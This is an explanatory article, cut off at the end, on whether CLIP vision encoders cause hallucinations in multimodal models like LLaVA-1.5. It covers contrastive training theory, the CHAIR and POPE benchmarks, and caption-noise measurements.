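# Do vision encoders such as CLIP cause hallucinations in multimodal language models?

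## How a multimodal language model sees, and why CLIP is blamed for its hallucinations

A multimodal language model takes images as well as text as input, so it can answer questions about a photograph. Most of these models have three parts. A vision encoder turns the image into vectors, or long lists of numbers. A connector, a small trained network, maps those vectors into the space in which the language model represents words. The language model then writes the answer. Developers have often taken the vision encoder from CLIP or one of its descendants. OpenAI published CLIP in 2021 and trained it to match images with captions from the web.

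Multimodal language models sometimes describe things that are not in the picture, such as a laptop on a bare desk. Researchers call this hallucination, and a common explanation is that the vision encoder, CLIP, causes it. On this account, CLIP's training rewards a rough match between picture and caption, so the encoder drops detail and the language model fills it in without evidence from the picture.

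### One image through LLaVA-1.5

Researchers usually study this question using LLaVA-1.5, which dates from October 2023. Current models far outperform it, but it is simple, its training data are public, and researchers were still running experiments on it in late 2026. Liu, Li and colleagues (*Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning*, 2023) built it from the CLIP encoder with the highest input resolution then available (ViT-L/14 at 336 pixels), a two-layer connector, and Vicuna-v1.5, a language model with 7 or 13 billion parameters.

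Suppose a user gives the model a photograph of a kitchen table with a bowl on it and no chair in view, and asks, "Is there a chair in the image?" The software first makes the photograph square and resizes it to 336 × 336 pixels. *Contextual inference from single objects in Vision-Language models* (2026) describes making it square by padding the sides, while *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models* (2024) describes cropping, which can remove an object at the edge before any network processes the image. Small print on a label can also be lost at this stage, whichever encoder is used.

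The encoder then divides the square into a 24 × 24 grid of 576 patches, each 14 × 14 pixels, and computes one vector, called a patch token, for each. The encoder's layers mix information between patches, so the token for a piece of tabletop also contains some information about the kitchen around it. *X-LLaVA* (2024), which describes a bilingual relative of the model, reports that each patch token has 1,024 numbers. A patch of 14 × 14 pixels in three colours has only 588. The tokens are therefore large enough to hold everything in the resized picture, so if the encoder loses detail, it is more likely because of what it was trained to keep than because the tokens are too small.

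Next the connector turns each patch token into a vector of 5,120 numbers, the length of a word vector in the 13-billion-parameter version. The original LLaVA, which Liu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Instruction Tuning*, had introduced half a year earlier, used a single matrix for this step. The 576 converted vectors go in front of the word vectors of the question, and the language model processes the whole row as one sequence. It writes its answer $a$ one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time:

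$$p(a \mid v, q) = \prod_i p(a_i \mid v, q, a_{<i})$$

Here $v$ stands for the image vectors, $q$ for the question and $a_{<i}$ for the part of the answer generated so far. The image is only one influence on each new word. In a long description, the words "kitchen" and "table" may make "chair" more likely even without any contribution from the image vectors.

Liu and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5 in two stages. They first froze the encoder and the language model and trained only the connector, on 558,000 images with captions. Then they trained the connector and the language model together on 665,000 examples, mostly questions and instructions about images. The encoder stayed frozen throughout, so LLaVA-1.5 gets its image features from CLIP as originally trained, and no later training could restore a detail that those features lack. This makes the model convenient for testing whether CLIP causes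 hallucinations.

Newer systems keep the general layout but change the number of views, pixels or tokens. LLaVA-NeXT encodes up to five views of an image separately and passes on as many as 2,880 tokens, according to *Don't Ask the LLM* (2026). InternVL3.5 takes in 448 × 448 pixels per view and merges each block of four tokens into one, leaving 256 tokens per view.

### How CLIP learned to match images and captions

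In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) collected 400 million images from the internet with their accompanying text, and trained an image encoder and a text encoder together. They had first tried training a network to predict the words of each caption in order, but it learned slowly. Predicting the words as an unordered set was three times as efficient, and matching captions to images was four times as efficient again. They chose the matching task partly because it looked easier, and critics of CLIP object to how easy it is.

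Training proceeds in batches of $N = 32{,}768$ image-caption pairs. The image encoder reduces image $i$ to a single vector $u_i$, the image embedding, and the text encoder reduces caption $j$ to a vector $w_j$. The code scales both to length one, so their dot product $u_i \cdot w_j$ is the cosine of the angle between them: 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles. The contrastive loss, in the standard form known as InfoNCE, is

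$$L_{\text{image}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \frac{\exp(u_i \cdot w_i/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp(u_i \cdot w_j/\tau)}$$

$$L_{\text{text}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \frac{\exp(u_i \cdot w_i/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp(u_j \cdot w_i/\tau)}$$

$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(L_{\text{image}} + L_{\text{text}})$$

The fraction in $L_{\text{image}}$ is the probability the model gives to the true caption of image $i$ among all the captions in the batch. The fraction in $L_{\text{text}}$ is the probability it gives to the true image for caption $i$ among all the images in the batch. The temperature $\tau$ is a positive number that the model learns along with its other parameters; the smaller it is, the more a small lead in similarity counts. Radford and colleagues started $\tau$ at 0.07 and capped $1/\tau$ at 100.

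Some arithmetic shows how the loss could leave detail out. A network that guesses has a loss of $\ln 32{,}768$, about 10.4. If $1/\tau$ is 100 and the kitchen photograph's cosine similarity to its own caption is 0.2 higher than to any other caption in the batch, the image side of the loss for that photograph is below 0.0001, and training has almost nothing left to correct. If the other captions concern football matches, cats and second-hand cars, the network may achieve that gap just by recognising a kitchen, whether or not there is a chair. The loss would rise to about 0.31 if the batch also included a caption that was right except for an invented chair, and its similarity was only 0.01 below the true caption's. Researchers call such a near-miss caption a hard negative. Ordinary CLIP training contains hard negatives only by chance, although a batch of 32,768 will usually include a few other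 kitchens, so there is some pressure to tell kitchens apart.

All of this acts on the image embedding $u_i$, which LLaVA-1.5 does not use. CLIP's encoder processes the patch tokens together with an extra vector called the class token, which collects information from them, and a linear map turns the class token's final state into $u_i$. The loss uses no other output of the image encoder, so it shapes the patch tokens only indirectly, through what they contribute to the class token. Liu and colleagues took this into account in the original LLaVA by comparing features from CLIP's last layer with features from the layer before it. The earlier layer did slightly better on ScienceQA, a set of school science questions (90.92% against 89.96%), and they guessed that the last layer focuses more on global, abstract properties of the image.

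Li, Koh and Du (2024), in *Exploring How Generative MLLMs Perceive More Than CLIP*, tested how much the patch tokens matter by training a version of LLaVA-1.5 whose language model received only the class token. Accuracy at telling whether one object in a photograph is to the left or right of another fell from 84.5% to 44.2%, where guessing gives 50%. This suggests that much of the spatial information LLaVA-1.5 relies on is in the patch tokens and was not usable from the class token. A poor image embedding is therefore weaker evidence that the patch tokens are poor. The patch tokens may still be inaccurate, since CLIP's training loss did not require any one of them to be accurate.

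### What counts as a hallucination, and how tests score it

*A Survey on Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (Liu, Xue et al., 2024) sorts hallucinations by what the model gets wrong. In an object hallucination, the model says an object is in the image when it is not. In an attribute hallucination, the object is there but the model gets a property wrong, such as the length of a man's hair or the colour of a cup. In a relation hallucination, the objects are there but the model gets their positions relative to each other wrong, such as saying a bicycle is in front of a man when it is not. The survey also separates wrong judgements, such as answering yes when asked whether there is a cat in an image without one, from wrong descriptions in free text.

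Omitting an object is a different failure from hallucinating one. *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues, 2018) excludes omissions because a caption is a summary and nobody expects it to list everything. The distinction matters for the case against CLIP because an encoder's failure to record the bowl on a kitchen table would explain why a model doesn't mention the bowl, but would not by itself explain why the model reports a chair that isn't there.

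Rohrbach and colleagues introduced the best-known measure for free captions, CHAIR (Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance). It comes in two versions:

$$\text{CHAIR}_i = \frac{\text{hallucinated objects}}{\text{all objects mentioned}} \qquad \text{CHAIR}_s = \frac{\text{captions with a hallucinated object}}{\text{all captions}}$$

In one of their examples, a captioning model described a woman with a cell phone sitting on a bench, but the image contained no bench. One of the three objects it mentioned was absent, so the caption has a CHAIR$_i$ of 0.33 and a CHAIR$_s$ of 1. The measure covers 80 kinds of object from COCO, a large collection of photographs with objects outlined and labelled by people. An object counts as present if it appears in either those labels or a human-written caption. A list of synonyms maps specific words to the 80 categories, so that "puppy" becomes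 "dog". *Plausible May Not Be Faithful* (2022) points out that without this mapping, CHAIR would count "dog" as a hallucination when the human caption has "puppy".

A model's CHAIR score depends heavily on how much it writes. In *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, Li, Du and colleagues (2023) asked the original LLaVA for a short caption and then for a brief description. The descriptions were about 40% longer, and the share of captions with a hallucinated object rose from 32.7% to 62.7%. InstructBLIP, which wrote the shortest captions, had the lowest score in the comparison.

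Li and colleagues designed POPE to get around this. It tests for object hallucination with yes/no questions such as "Is there a chair in the image?" They took 500 COCO photographs and wrote six questions for each, three about objects that are present and three about objects that are not. They chose the absent objects in one of three ways. In the random setting, they picked them at random. In the popular setting, they used the most frequent objects in the whole collection that are missing from the photograph. In the adversarial setting, they used the absent objects that most often appear together with the ones in the photograph, so a kitchen table without a chair leads to a question about a chair.

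Because the questions are balanced, guessing gives 50% accuracy. The main score, however, is F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the model's yes answers that are right) and recall (the share of present objects that the model confirms). A model that always answers yes has a precision of 50% and a recall of 100%, which comes to an F1 of 66.7. The F1 scores that Liu and colleagues published with LLaVA-1.5 have to be read against that floor:

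| | Random | Popular | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answering yes | 66.7 | 66.7 | 66.7 |
| LLaVA, 7B | 76.3 | 72.2 | 70.1 |
| LLaVA-1.5, 7B | 87.3 | 86.1 | 84.2 |
| LLaVA-1.5, 13B | 87.1 | 86.2 | 84.5 |

In Li and colleagues' tests, the original LLaVA did even worse, answering yes to 99% of the adversarial questions. Its encoder may still have registered the difference. Some of what POPE recorded as hallucination in early models was a habit of agreeing, which Liu and colleagues trace in LLaVA to training data that contained few questions with short yes/no answers. LLaVA-1.5 added such questions and scored eleven to fourteen points higher. Its resolution and connector also changed, so the new data may not explain the whole gain, but both models used encoders trained with the same kind of contrastive method.

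The drop from random to adversarial questions is harder to interpret. For InstructBLIP, recall stays at about 93% to 94%, while precision falls from 85% to 68%. The model still confirms objects that are present, but it more often accepts absent objects that fit the scene. This pattern could come from a language model that associates chairs with tables, or from an encoder that learned from captions to give all dining scenes similar vectors, and POPE alone can't distinguish between the two.

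Models' answers to POPE's questions agree well with what they write freely. InstructBLIP answered no for 1,303 objects, and none of them appeared in its captions. But POPE covers only objects, so testing attributes requires an extension such as *H-POPE* (2024).

### The four premises of the case against CLIP

The argument that CLIP causes hallucinations can be written as four premises:

1. Contrastive training discards visual detail that is not needed to match an image with its caption.
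2. The captions are brief and often wrong, so they give the encoder little reason to record much.
3. The resulting features fit the language model's space badly.
4. The language model fills what is missing with plausible content.

Liu, Ji and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating and Mitigating Object Hallucinations in Pretrained Vision-Language (CLIP) Models*, argue for the premises about training and captions. They built OHD-Caps, a benchmark that tests whether CLIP can pick a true caption from among false ones. CLIP did poorly, which they attribute to how it was trained. They argue that web captions are "often brief and noisy", and that the wrong captions in a batch usually differ so much from the right one that the encoder can succeed without using the picture's finer details, such as the chair in the kitchen example, which made no difference to the loss. Radford and colleagues confirm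 that many of the texts they trained CLIP on were a single sentence.

In their survey, Liu and colleagues discuss every premise except the one about captions, but they list the causes separately and do not join them into one argument. They write that contrastive learning concentrates on salient objects and misses background, counts and relations. They consider simple connectors a risk and cite work that found a wide gap between visual and textual features in LLaVA. They also describe language models that favour fluent patterns over the image. Some of the causes they list are unrelated to the encoder, such as training sets in which the answer to most yes/no questions is yes.

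CLIP's training to match images with text does not ensure that its output fits a language model. CLIP matched its image embeddings to the vectors of its own text encoder, which LLaVA-1.5 discards. LLaVA-1.5 instead uses Vicuna, a language model that learned from text alone and represents words in a different space. CLIP's training also never required the patch tokens to match any text. The connector has to bridge these gaps, and its training begins with 558,000 captioned images, compared with CLIP's 400 million.

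The case against CLIP depends more on the premise that the language model fills gaps than on its other premises. Poor features alone would lead to omissions, vague answers or an admission that the picture is unclear. A model that fills gaps from expectation might also hallucinate when the features are perfect, because a strong enough expectation can override evidence that is there. Anyone who blames CLIP therefore needs to show that the gaps exist and that the hallucinations occur where the gaps are.

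Liu and colleagues, in their work on LLaVA-1.5, suggest how an encoder's limits could lead to hallucination. Part of the model's training text consists of detailed descriptions that a text-only version of GPT-4 wrote from captions and object coordinates, without access to the images. If a description names things that the encoder cannot resolve, the model can only reproduce it by guessing, and so it learns to hallucinate. They report that hallucination in detailed descriptions fell significantly when they raised the input resolution to 448 pixels, but they give no figure, and the high-resolution version gained half a point at most on the POPE benchmark. If they are right, the fault lies in a mismatch between the encoder and the training text, and either better visual features or less detailed descriptions would reduce hallucination. They achieved the higher resolution by cutting the image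 into tiles for an ordinary CLIP encoder, so the improvement did not require training the encoder with a different objective.

*Do Vision Encoders Truly Explain Object Hallucination?* (2025) re-examines the OHD-Caps claim and concludes that the encoder's limits alone need not be the cause of hallucinations.

### Three places where an error can arise

Suppose that LLaVA-1.5 wrongly answers yes to the question about the chair. The patch tokens may not hold enough information to tell a kitchen with a chair from one without. *Encoded but Unused* (2026) calls this a representation failure, meaning that the model's internal visual vectors lack the evidence needed for the right answer. In a utilization failure, the vectors contain the evidence but the answer does not reflect it. The paper's example is a red traffic light that the model calls green. Representation failures call for a better encoder,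 while utilization failures call for better use of the encoded evidence.

The connector sits between the vision encoder and the language model. The encoder may record that there is no chair, but the connector may then lose that information or convert it into vectors that the language model cannot use. In *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures*, Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues (2026) suspect that many failures come from this kind of difficulty translating between visual and language representations, and they argue that larger models will not solve it. CLIP would be only partly to blame for a translation error, because the language model and the connector's training also contribute to it.

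Tests that ask CLIP to match images with captions are the easiest to run but the least useful for finding where a multimodal language model fails. They rely on CLIP's image embedding and text encoder, neither of which LLaVA-1.5 uses. *A Comprehensive Analysis for Visual Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) compared CLIP with LLaVA on POPE's random setting. CLIP preferred the sentence with the true object 83.33% of the time, while LLaVA, which used CLIP as its encoder, scored 91.33%. In at least some of the cases CLIP got wrong, the patch tokens evidently still contained the information needed to answer correctly.

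A probe is a more direct test of what the encoder recorded. It is a small classifier that researchers train on a network's internal vectors to find out what can be read from them. If a probe on the patch tokens can detect whether an image contains a chair, the encoder recorded that information. If the probe fails, the information may still be there in a form too complicated for the probe to read. Running the same probe before and after the connector can show whether the information survives that step. *Encoded but Unused* probes the visual vectors inside the language model, after the connector, so it would count anything the encoder recorded but the connector destroyed as never encoded.

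When a probe finds the right answer inside a model that answers wrongly, the cause may be a bias in the model's output. *Seen but Unsaid* (2026) cites work on text-only models in which probes recovered answers that the models' own scoring missed because of such a bias. If correcting the bias closes the gap between the probe's accuracy and the model's, there was no deeper failure. The original LLaVA, which answered yes 99% of the time, is an obvious candidate for this correction.

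Replacing or repairing the encoder tests causation more directly, because researchers can count hallucinations before and after. But a new encoder usually needs a newly trained connector, and often a retrained language model, so replacing it changes both what the features contain and how well the language model can use them.

To examine the language model's role in hallucinations, researchers can compare its errors with what it predicts from text alone, which is called its language prior. Rohrbach and colleagues did an early version of this in 2018. One of their captioning models described a plate of broccoli and added a fork that was not there. A classifier given only the image predicted bowl, broccoli, carrot and dining table. A language model given only the preceding words listed fork first. This suggests that the error came from the language model's predictions. The same result would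 not be conclusive for a model built on CLIP, because CLIP's encoder also learned from captions and may have picked up the same association between broccoli and forks.

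## Theory: what contrastive training requires an encoder to keep

The case against CLIP starts from the premise that contrastive training discards visual detail that is not needed to match images with captions. Several groups have tried to derive this from the loss by working out what an encoder that reaches the lowest possible loss must record about an image and what it can drop. They disagree, mostly because each replaces CLIP's objective with a slightly different one that is easier to analyse.

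### Sufficient and minimally sufficient representations

The theory measures information in bits. If a dog belongs to one of eight equally likely breeds, three yes/no questions settle which, so the breed is worth 3 bits. The entropy $H(X)$ of an image $X$ is the average number of bits it takes to pin the image down. The mutual information between an image and its caption $C$ is the amount by which reading the caption reduces that number:

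$$I(X;C) = H(X) - H(X \mid C)$$

It comes out the same if the image and caption swap places, and it is zero if they are unrelated.

Let $Z$ be the vector that an encoder computes from an image $X$ with caption $C$. Bleeker, Hendriksen and colleagues (2024), in *Demonstrating and Reducing Shortcuts in Vision-Language Representation Learning*, call $Z$ sufficient for the caption if $I(Z;C) = I(X;C)$, meaning that $Z$ holds all the information the image shares with the caption. A sufficient $Z$ is minimally sufficient if $I(Z;X)$ is as small as possible, so that $Z$ holds no other information about the image.

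Suppose dog photographs vary in only three independent ways: breed (eight options, 3 bits), coat colour (four options, 2 bits), and the dog's position (left or right, 1 bit). Each photograph then holds 6 bits of information. Each caption names only the breed, so it shares 3 bits with its photograph.

| What the vector records | Bits about the image | Bits shared with the caption | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
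| Breed | 3 | 3 | Minimally sufficient |
| Breed and colour | 5 | 3 | Sufficient |
| Breed, colour and position | 6 | 3 | Sufficient |
| Colour and position | 3 | 0 | Not sufficient |

A language model can get the dog's colour from the vector if CLIP's training leads to the third row, but has to guess it if training leads to the top row. The dispute is about which of the sufficient rows, if any, the loss favours.

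### The argument that training compresses

Wang, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Minimal Sufficient Representation in Contrastive Learning*, argue for the top row. Processing a signal can't add information about its source, so the vectors $Z_X$ and $Z_C$ that the two encoders compute can't share more than the image and caption do:

$$I(X;C) \ge I(X;Z_C) \ge I(Z_X;Z_C)$$

Contrastive training pushes the right-hand quantity up towards the left-hand one. With powerful encoders and enough data, the two become equal, and the image vector is then sufficient. This much is uncontroversial. Wang and colleagues also claim, without proof, that the vector is approximately minimal, because each modality is supervised only by the other. It is reasonable to guess that a network will not learn what training does not reward, but the inequality above does not imply it.

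If minimality holds, they can calculate the damage. Let $T$ be the answer to some question about the image. Then

$$I(X;T) = I(Z_{\min};T) + I(X;T \mid C)$$

The last term is the information about the answer that is in the image but not in the caption, and the minimally sufficient vector loses all of it. The loss is zero for a question about the dog's breed, but for a question about its colour it is the full 2 bits needed to identify the answer.

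Their experiments used image-only models such as SimCLR, which learns by matching two altered copies of the same picture. They added a training term that made the vector hold enough information to reconstruct the picture. For SimCLR trained on CIFAR10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, accuracy on CIFAR10 barely changed (85.76% to 85.78%), but accuracy at recognising flower species rose from 42.81% to 54.16%. So the ordinary vectors either lacked useful information or held it in a less accessible form. A similar term also helped networks trained on plain class labels, which suggests that narrow training targets in general have this effect.

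Wang and colleagues also tried penalising unshared information directly. Accuracy changed little, and they concluded that little unshared information was left to remove. But they chose the strength of the penalty based on accuracy on the original dataset, which could have favoured a penalty too weak to remove much.

Bleeker and colleagues apply the argument to captions. In their example, one caption of a photograph mentions boats and a red car, and another mentions boats and a car on a street. If training makes the image vector minimally sufficient for the first caption, it suppresses the street, so the vector cannot hold everything the two captions describe. They take the premise of minimality from Wang and colleagues and acknowledge that the objective doesn't explicitly require compression.

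An encoder may also need to keep details that a particular caption omits, because other captions mention them. Suppose that one dog caption in ten also names the colour, regardless of what the dog looks like. Image and caption now share 3.2 bits on average. A sufficient vector must record the colour of every dog, since nothing in a photograph reveals whether its caption will mention colour. The minimally sufficient vector grows from 3 bits to 5. Across 400 million web captions, most kinds of detail probably come up sometimes, and an ideal encoder would keep all of them. But the incentive to keep colour is weak because it accounts for only 0.2 of the 3.2 bits, and a real network that stops short of the optimum may fail to encode it.

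### The reply that nothing penalises extra detail

Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Multimodal Representations through an Information Bottleneck*, reject the inference that a sufficient representation is also minimal. Minimising InfoNCE maximises a lower bound on the information that the two vectors share, but it does not restrict what else they contain. In the dog example, the vectors in the first three rows of the table all share 3 bits with the caption, so maximising mutual information does not favour any of them over the others. The survey *Dependency, Compression, and Synergy* (2026) likewise classes CLIP as pure mutual-information maximisation.

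Almudévar and colleagues tested this on DSprites, MPI3D and Shapes3D, three sets of simple images labelled with the factors that produced them, such as shape, size and colour. They used InfoNCE to train an image encoder together with a second encoder, which received all but one of these factors instead of a caption. They then trained a linear classifier to recover the missing factor from the image vector. If the loss alone removed unshared information, the classifier would be unable to recover that factor.

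Each number in the table is the percentage of the uncertainty about the missing factor that the classifier removed. The first number in each cell is for a convolutional network, and the second is for a small vision transformer. LLaVA-1.5's encoder is also a vision transformer.

| Missing factor | DSprites | MPI3D | Shapes3D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location | 16.1 / 2.8 | 12.4 / 2.8 | 8.5 / 1.1 |
| Shape | 77.1 / 64.9 | 10.3 / 7.0 | 8.7 / 8.7 |
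| Size | 66.3 / 30.7 | 37.8 / 20.8 | 7.2 / 6.9 |
| Object colour | – | 68.8 / 63.5 | 54.1 / 53.5 |

These results show that contrastive training does not always remove information that the captions omit. More than half of the information about colour survived in every test, although nothing rewarded the encoder for keeping it. The results offer CLIP only limited support, however, because a linear classifier could recover almost nothing about location from the transformer's vectors. The figures are lower bounds, because a more flexible classifier might have recovered more.

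Results from these small networks are hard to extrapolate to CLIP. Almudévar and colleagues found that deeper encoders removed more unshared information, and CLIP's encoder is far deeper than theirs. But they also found that lower temperatures preserved more of it, and CLIP's temperature falls during training to 0.01, the lowest value its designers allowed. They did not test both at CLIP's scale, so it is unclear which effect would be larger.

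### Why exact matching does force compression

Almudévar and colleagues also have a theorem that supports the opposite conclusion. According to the theorem, if image vectors and caption vectors are perfectly aligned, neither can contain information that the other lacks. Perfect alignment here means that the similarities among the images follow the same pattern as those among their captions. Suppose a photograph of a yellow Labrador and one of a brown Labrador both have the caption "a Labrador". The captions get identical vectors, so under perfect alignment the photographs must too, and their vectors can't record the difference in colour. Keeping that detail would make the alignment imperfect. Almudévar and colleagues label the theorem informal, and note that on a finite set of examples alignment can reach its maximum while some unshared information remains.

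An encoder that keeps more detail will tend to match captions less closely, which makes it awkward to blame CLIP both for dropping detail and for producing features that fit language badly. Almudévar and colleagues even suggest that a text decoder can misread detail it never learned to use and so describe things that are not in the image. They trained a Q-Former, a type of connector, on COCO with a frozen language model, and added a penalty on the distance between matching image and caption vectors. A moderate penalty raised the CIDEr score, which measures agreement with human captions, from 91.7 to 93.0, while a stronger one lowered it to 90.5. They support the claim about misread detail with only a handful of sample captions and did not count hallucinations.

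Most proofs that contrastive learning compresses rely on exact matching in some form. In *Identifiability Results for Multimodal Contrastive Learning*, Daunhawer, Bizeul and colleagues (2023) prove that training can recover the factors two modalities share, up to a reversible re-encoding. In place of InfoNCE, they analyse a loss that sums the distances between matching vectors and subtracts a term for how widely the vectors spread out.

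Cai, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Value of Cross-Modal Misalignment in Multimodal Representation Learning*, use the same stand-in to study bad captions. They prove that the ideal vectors exclude any property that the captions omit or sometimes get wrong, as when a caption describes a black cat as red. The result about errors depends heavily on the choice of objective. If captions always named the dog's colour and were right nine times in ten, with the errors spread evenly, they would share 1.37 of the 2 bits of colour information with the image. A sufficient vector would therefore have to keep the colour, but in Cai and colleagues' model an occasional error removes it. They acknowledge that their objective and InfoNCE may have different solutions.

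Gui, Ma and Ma (2025), in *Multi-modal contrastive learning adapts to intrinsic dimensions of shared latent variables*, study a setting closer to CLIP's, InfoNCE with a learned temperature. In one experiment, they generated pairs of 20-number inputs that had only two numbers in common and let the encoders output three-dimensional vectors. After training, the outputs varied in only two dimensions. They also prove that, with unlimited data and unrestricted encoders, the ideal vectors have exactly as many dimensions as the shared information. An extra dimension would vary while the partner's vector did not change, so matching pairs would no longer have identical vectors. The reply that InfoNCE does not penalise keeping extra information is therefore true of mutual information but not always of the loss.

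The proof assumes that some image encoder and text encoder can give every image and its caption the same vector and still capture all the information the two share. Ordinary captions probably violate this assumption. If one photograph can have either the red-car caption or the street caption, both captions would need the same vector, which would lose the information that distinguishes them.

Some evidence also suggests that alignment can be harmless in practice. Thoreau, Levillain and Derksen (2025), in *Can multimodal representation learning by alignment preserve modality-specific information?*, prove that linear encoders lose unshared information when training aligns them. They model alignment as predicting one vector from the other, not as InfoNCE. But when they trained networks on real radar and optical images of forests, stronger alignment did not reduce accuracy at identifying tree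 species. They suspect the reason is that the radar images added no information to the optical ones.

CLIP is far from matching images and text exactly. Its image vectors and text vectors lie in different regions of the shared space, a separation known as the modality gap. The size of this gap is not a measure of how much detail CLIP's image vectors keep, because a gap can arise even when neither encoder has richer input. In *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning*, Mager, Nassar and Hansen (2026) produced one without any difference in modality. They gave two encoders with identical starting weights differently altered copies of the same handwritten digits, and at a temperature of 0.01 the two sets of vectors separated almost at once. They attribute this to the loss, which can push wrong pairs apart by moving all of one encoder's vectors away from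 all of the other's.

### Why easy negatives teach little

Even where an ideal encoder would keep a detail, training has to supply a reason to learn it, and the kitchen example showed that wrong captions that are easy to rule out supply little. The strength of the training signal can be calculated. Suppose that an image has a similarity of 0.30 to its own caption and 0.20 and 0.10 to two wrong ones. At a temperature of 0.01, the probability that the model gives to the right caption is

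$$p = \frac{e^{30}}{e^{30} + e^{20} + e^{10}} \approx 0.99995$$

Now add a hard negative with a similarity of 0.295. The probability falls to about 0.62:

$$p = \frac{e^{30}}{e^{30} + e^{29.5} + e^{20} + e^{10}} \approx 0.62$$

Almudévar and colleagues derive that training pulls an image towards its own caption with a force of $(1-p)/\tau$. This force is about 0.0045 without the hard negative and 38 with it, more than 8,000 times as strong. Nearly all of the extra force separates the image from the hard negative, so the encoder has to detect whatever distinguishes the two captions. When Bleeker and colleagues stamped matching numbers on images and captions, which made every wrong caption easy to rule out, the models came to rely on the numbers.

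Easy negatives matter more at a higher temperature or in a larger batch. At CLIP's starting temperature of 0.07, the same three similarities give the right caption a probability of only 0.77, so easy negatives do affect what the encoder learns early in training. In a full batch, their small contributions also add up. If all 32,767 wrong captions had a similarity of 0.20, the right one would have a probability of about 0.40 even at the lowest temperature. If they were all at 0.10, it would be back above 0.9999. Because CLIP's batches are huge, easy negatives continue to have some effect later in training, but this mostly favours features that separate many images at once, such as the type of scene.

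### What the batch size does and does not limit

A related argument holds that CLIP can't learn more than a few bits per image, because its batch size caps the loss's estimate of mutual information. If $U$ and $W$ are the image and caption embeddings, $N$ is the batch size and $L$ is the expected loss, then

$$I(U;W) \ge \log N - L$$

The loss can't fall below zero, so the right-hand side can't exceed $\log N$. For CLIP's batches of 32,768, this maximum is exactly 15 bits, which would be very little information about a photograph.

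However, the inequality gives only a lower bound on the shared information. In the dog example, batches of four captions could guarantee at most 2 bits. Over many batches, every breed would still be compared with every other, so the encoder could learn to separate all eight, which takes 3 bits. The inequality also covers only the information that the image and caption embeddings share, not the detail that just one of them holds. Batch size does limit the incentive to learn distinctions that matter only for telling near-duplicates apart.

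### The geometric limits of cosine matching

The arguments so far concern what training encourages. Kang, Song and colleagues (2025) make the stronger claim in *Is CLIP ideal?* that no training could produce an ideal CLIP. They set out four conditions for an ideal CLIP and argue that if a space of unit vectors compared by cosine similarity meets the condition about objects, it can't meet any of the other three.

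The condition about objects is that an image must be more similar to a text naming something in it than to a text naming something absent. Images of the same object with different attributes must also be more similar to each other than to images of a different object. From this Kang and colleagues derive where an image of two objects has to go. They look for the vector that is as close as possible to both objects and as far as possible from all others. Writing $\mathbf{i}(x)$ for the embedding of an image of object $x$, they obtain the normalised sum

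$$\mathbf{i}(x,y) = \frac{\mathbf{i}(x) + \mathbf{i}(y)}{\lVert \mathbf{i}(x) + \mathbf{i}(y) \rVert}$$

The attribute condition requires the embedding space to record which attribute belongs to which object. The assumption is that "red" shifts the vector of any object by the same amount in the same direction. A picture of a red car and a black ball then has the vector car + ball + red + black, and so does a picture of a black car and a red ball. Since the two pictures have the same vector, every caption matches both equally well.

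For spatial relations, they represent a scene as the sum of its object vectors plus a small extra vector for its layout. They consider three images, A, B and C. Image A shares an object's location with B and a spatial relation with C, so its layout vector should resemble both of theirs. However, it is similar to B's only to the extent that it is opposed to C's.

Part of the negation condition is that a text and its negation must be less similar than any other pair. Kang and colleagues conclude that the embedding of "not $x$" must be the exact opposite of the embedding of "$x$". "Not a cat" and "not a dog" would then be exactly as similar as "a cat" and "a dog", but they should be more similar, since both are true of almost everything.

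The proof about attributes is weaker than it looks, because it requires the best possible position when the condition about objects only requires some similarities to be larger than others. If the space has a spare direction at right angles to all the object and attribute vectors, the picture of the red car and black ball can move a tenth of a unit along it, and the picture with the colours swapped can move a tenth of a unit the other way. After rescaling to length one, the similarities to the object texts all shrink by the same 0.5%, so their order is unchanged, but the similarity between the two pictures falls from 1 to 0.98. If each caption moves with its picture, a temperature of 0.01 turns that gap into odds of about 7 to 1 for the right caption. The proof also assumes that "red" has the same direction for every object. Kang and colleagues show that random deviations from this direction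 do not invalidate their proof, but a consistent difference between the red of cars and the red of balls would.

Cosine similarity can therefore easily capture which things are in a picture, but the scores differ only slightly when the same things are combined differently. Training would need hard negatives to widen those differences. This could help explain attribute and relation hallucinations. It explains much less about object hallucinations, because distinguishing present objects from absent ones is the condition that Kang and colleagues consider achievable.

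### From the image embedding to the patch tokens

All of these results describe the image embedding, or an idealised version of it, not the patch tokens that LLaVA-1.5 reads. CLIP computes the embedding from the class token and patch tokens in the previous layer, so those tokens together hold at least as much about the image as the embedding does, and possibly far more. A proof that the embedding drops a dog's colour would therefore not show that the patch tokens drop it. Kang and colleagues rely on this difference in their proposed repair, which leaves CLIP's encoders unchanged and compares patch tokens with text tokens.

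The theory also does not guarantee that the patch tokens contain the detail. If a detail never affects the embedding, the loss neither rewards nor penalizes keeping it in those tokens. Whether it remains then depends on the architecture and the course of training. In Almudévar and colleagues' small transformers, for example, the same loss left colour easy to read and location almost impossible to read.

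## Experiments that vary the training captions

Researchers can measure how much a real encoder loses through poor captions by training it again on the same images with different captions. The term "noisy captions" covers three different faults. A caption can be wrong, like "one owner, low mileage" under a photograph of a kitchen, or brief, like "our kitchen". Captions can also be one-sided as a group, as when thousands of kitchen captions nearly always name the table and hardly ever the chairs. If brief captions vary in what they mention, training still rewards the encoder somewhat for recording all of those things. With one-sided captions, the reward for recording the rarely mentioned objects is much weaker.

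### How often captions have each fault

*No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* (2024) measures how many captions are wrong by searching each image and its caption separately for a long list of concepts. A pair counts as mismatched if the two searches find no concept in common.

| Dataset | Mismatched pairs |
|---|---|
| CC3M | 16.81% |
| CC12M | 17.25% |
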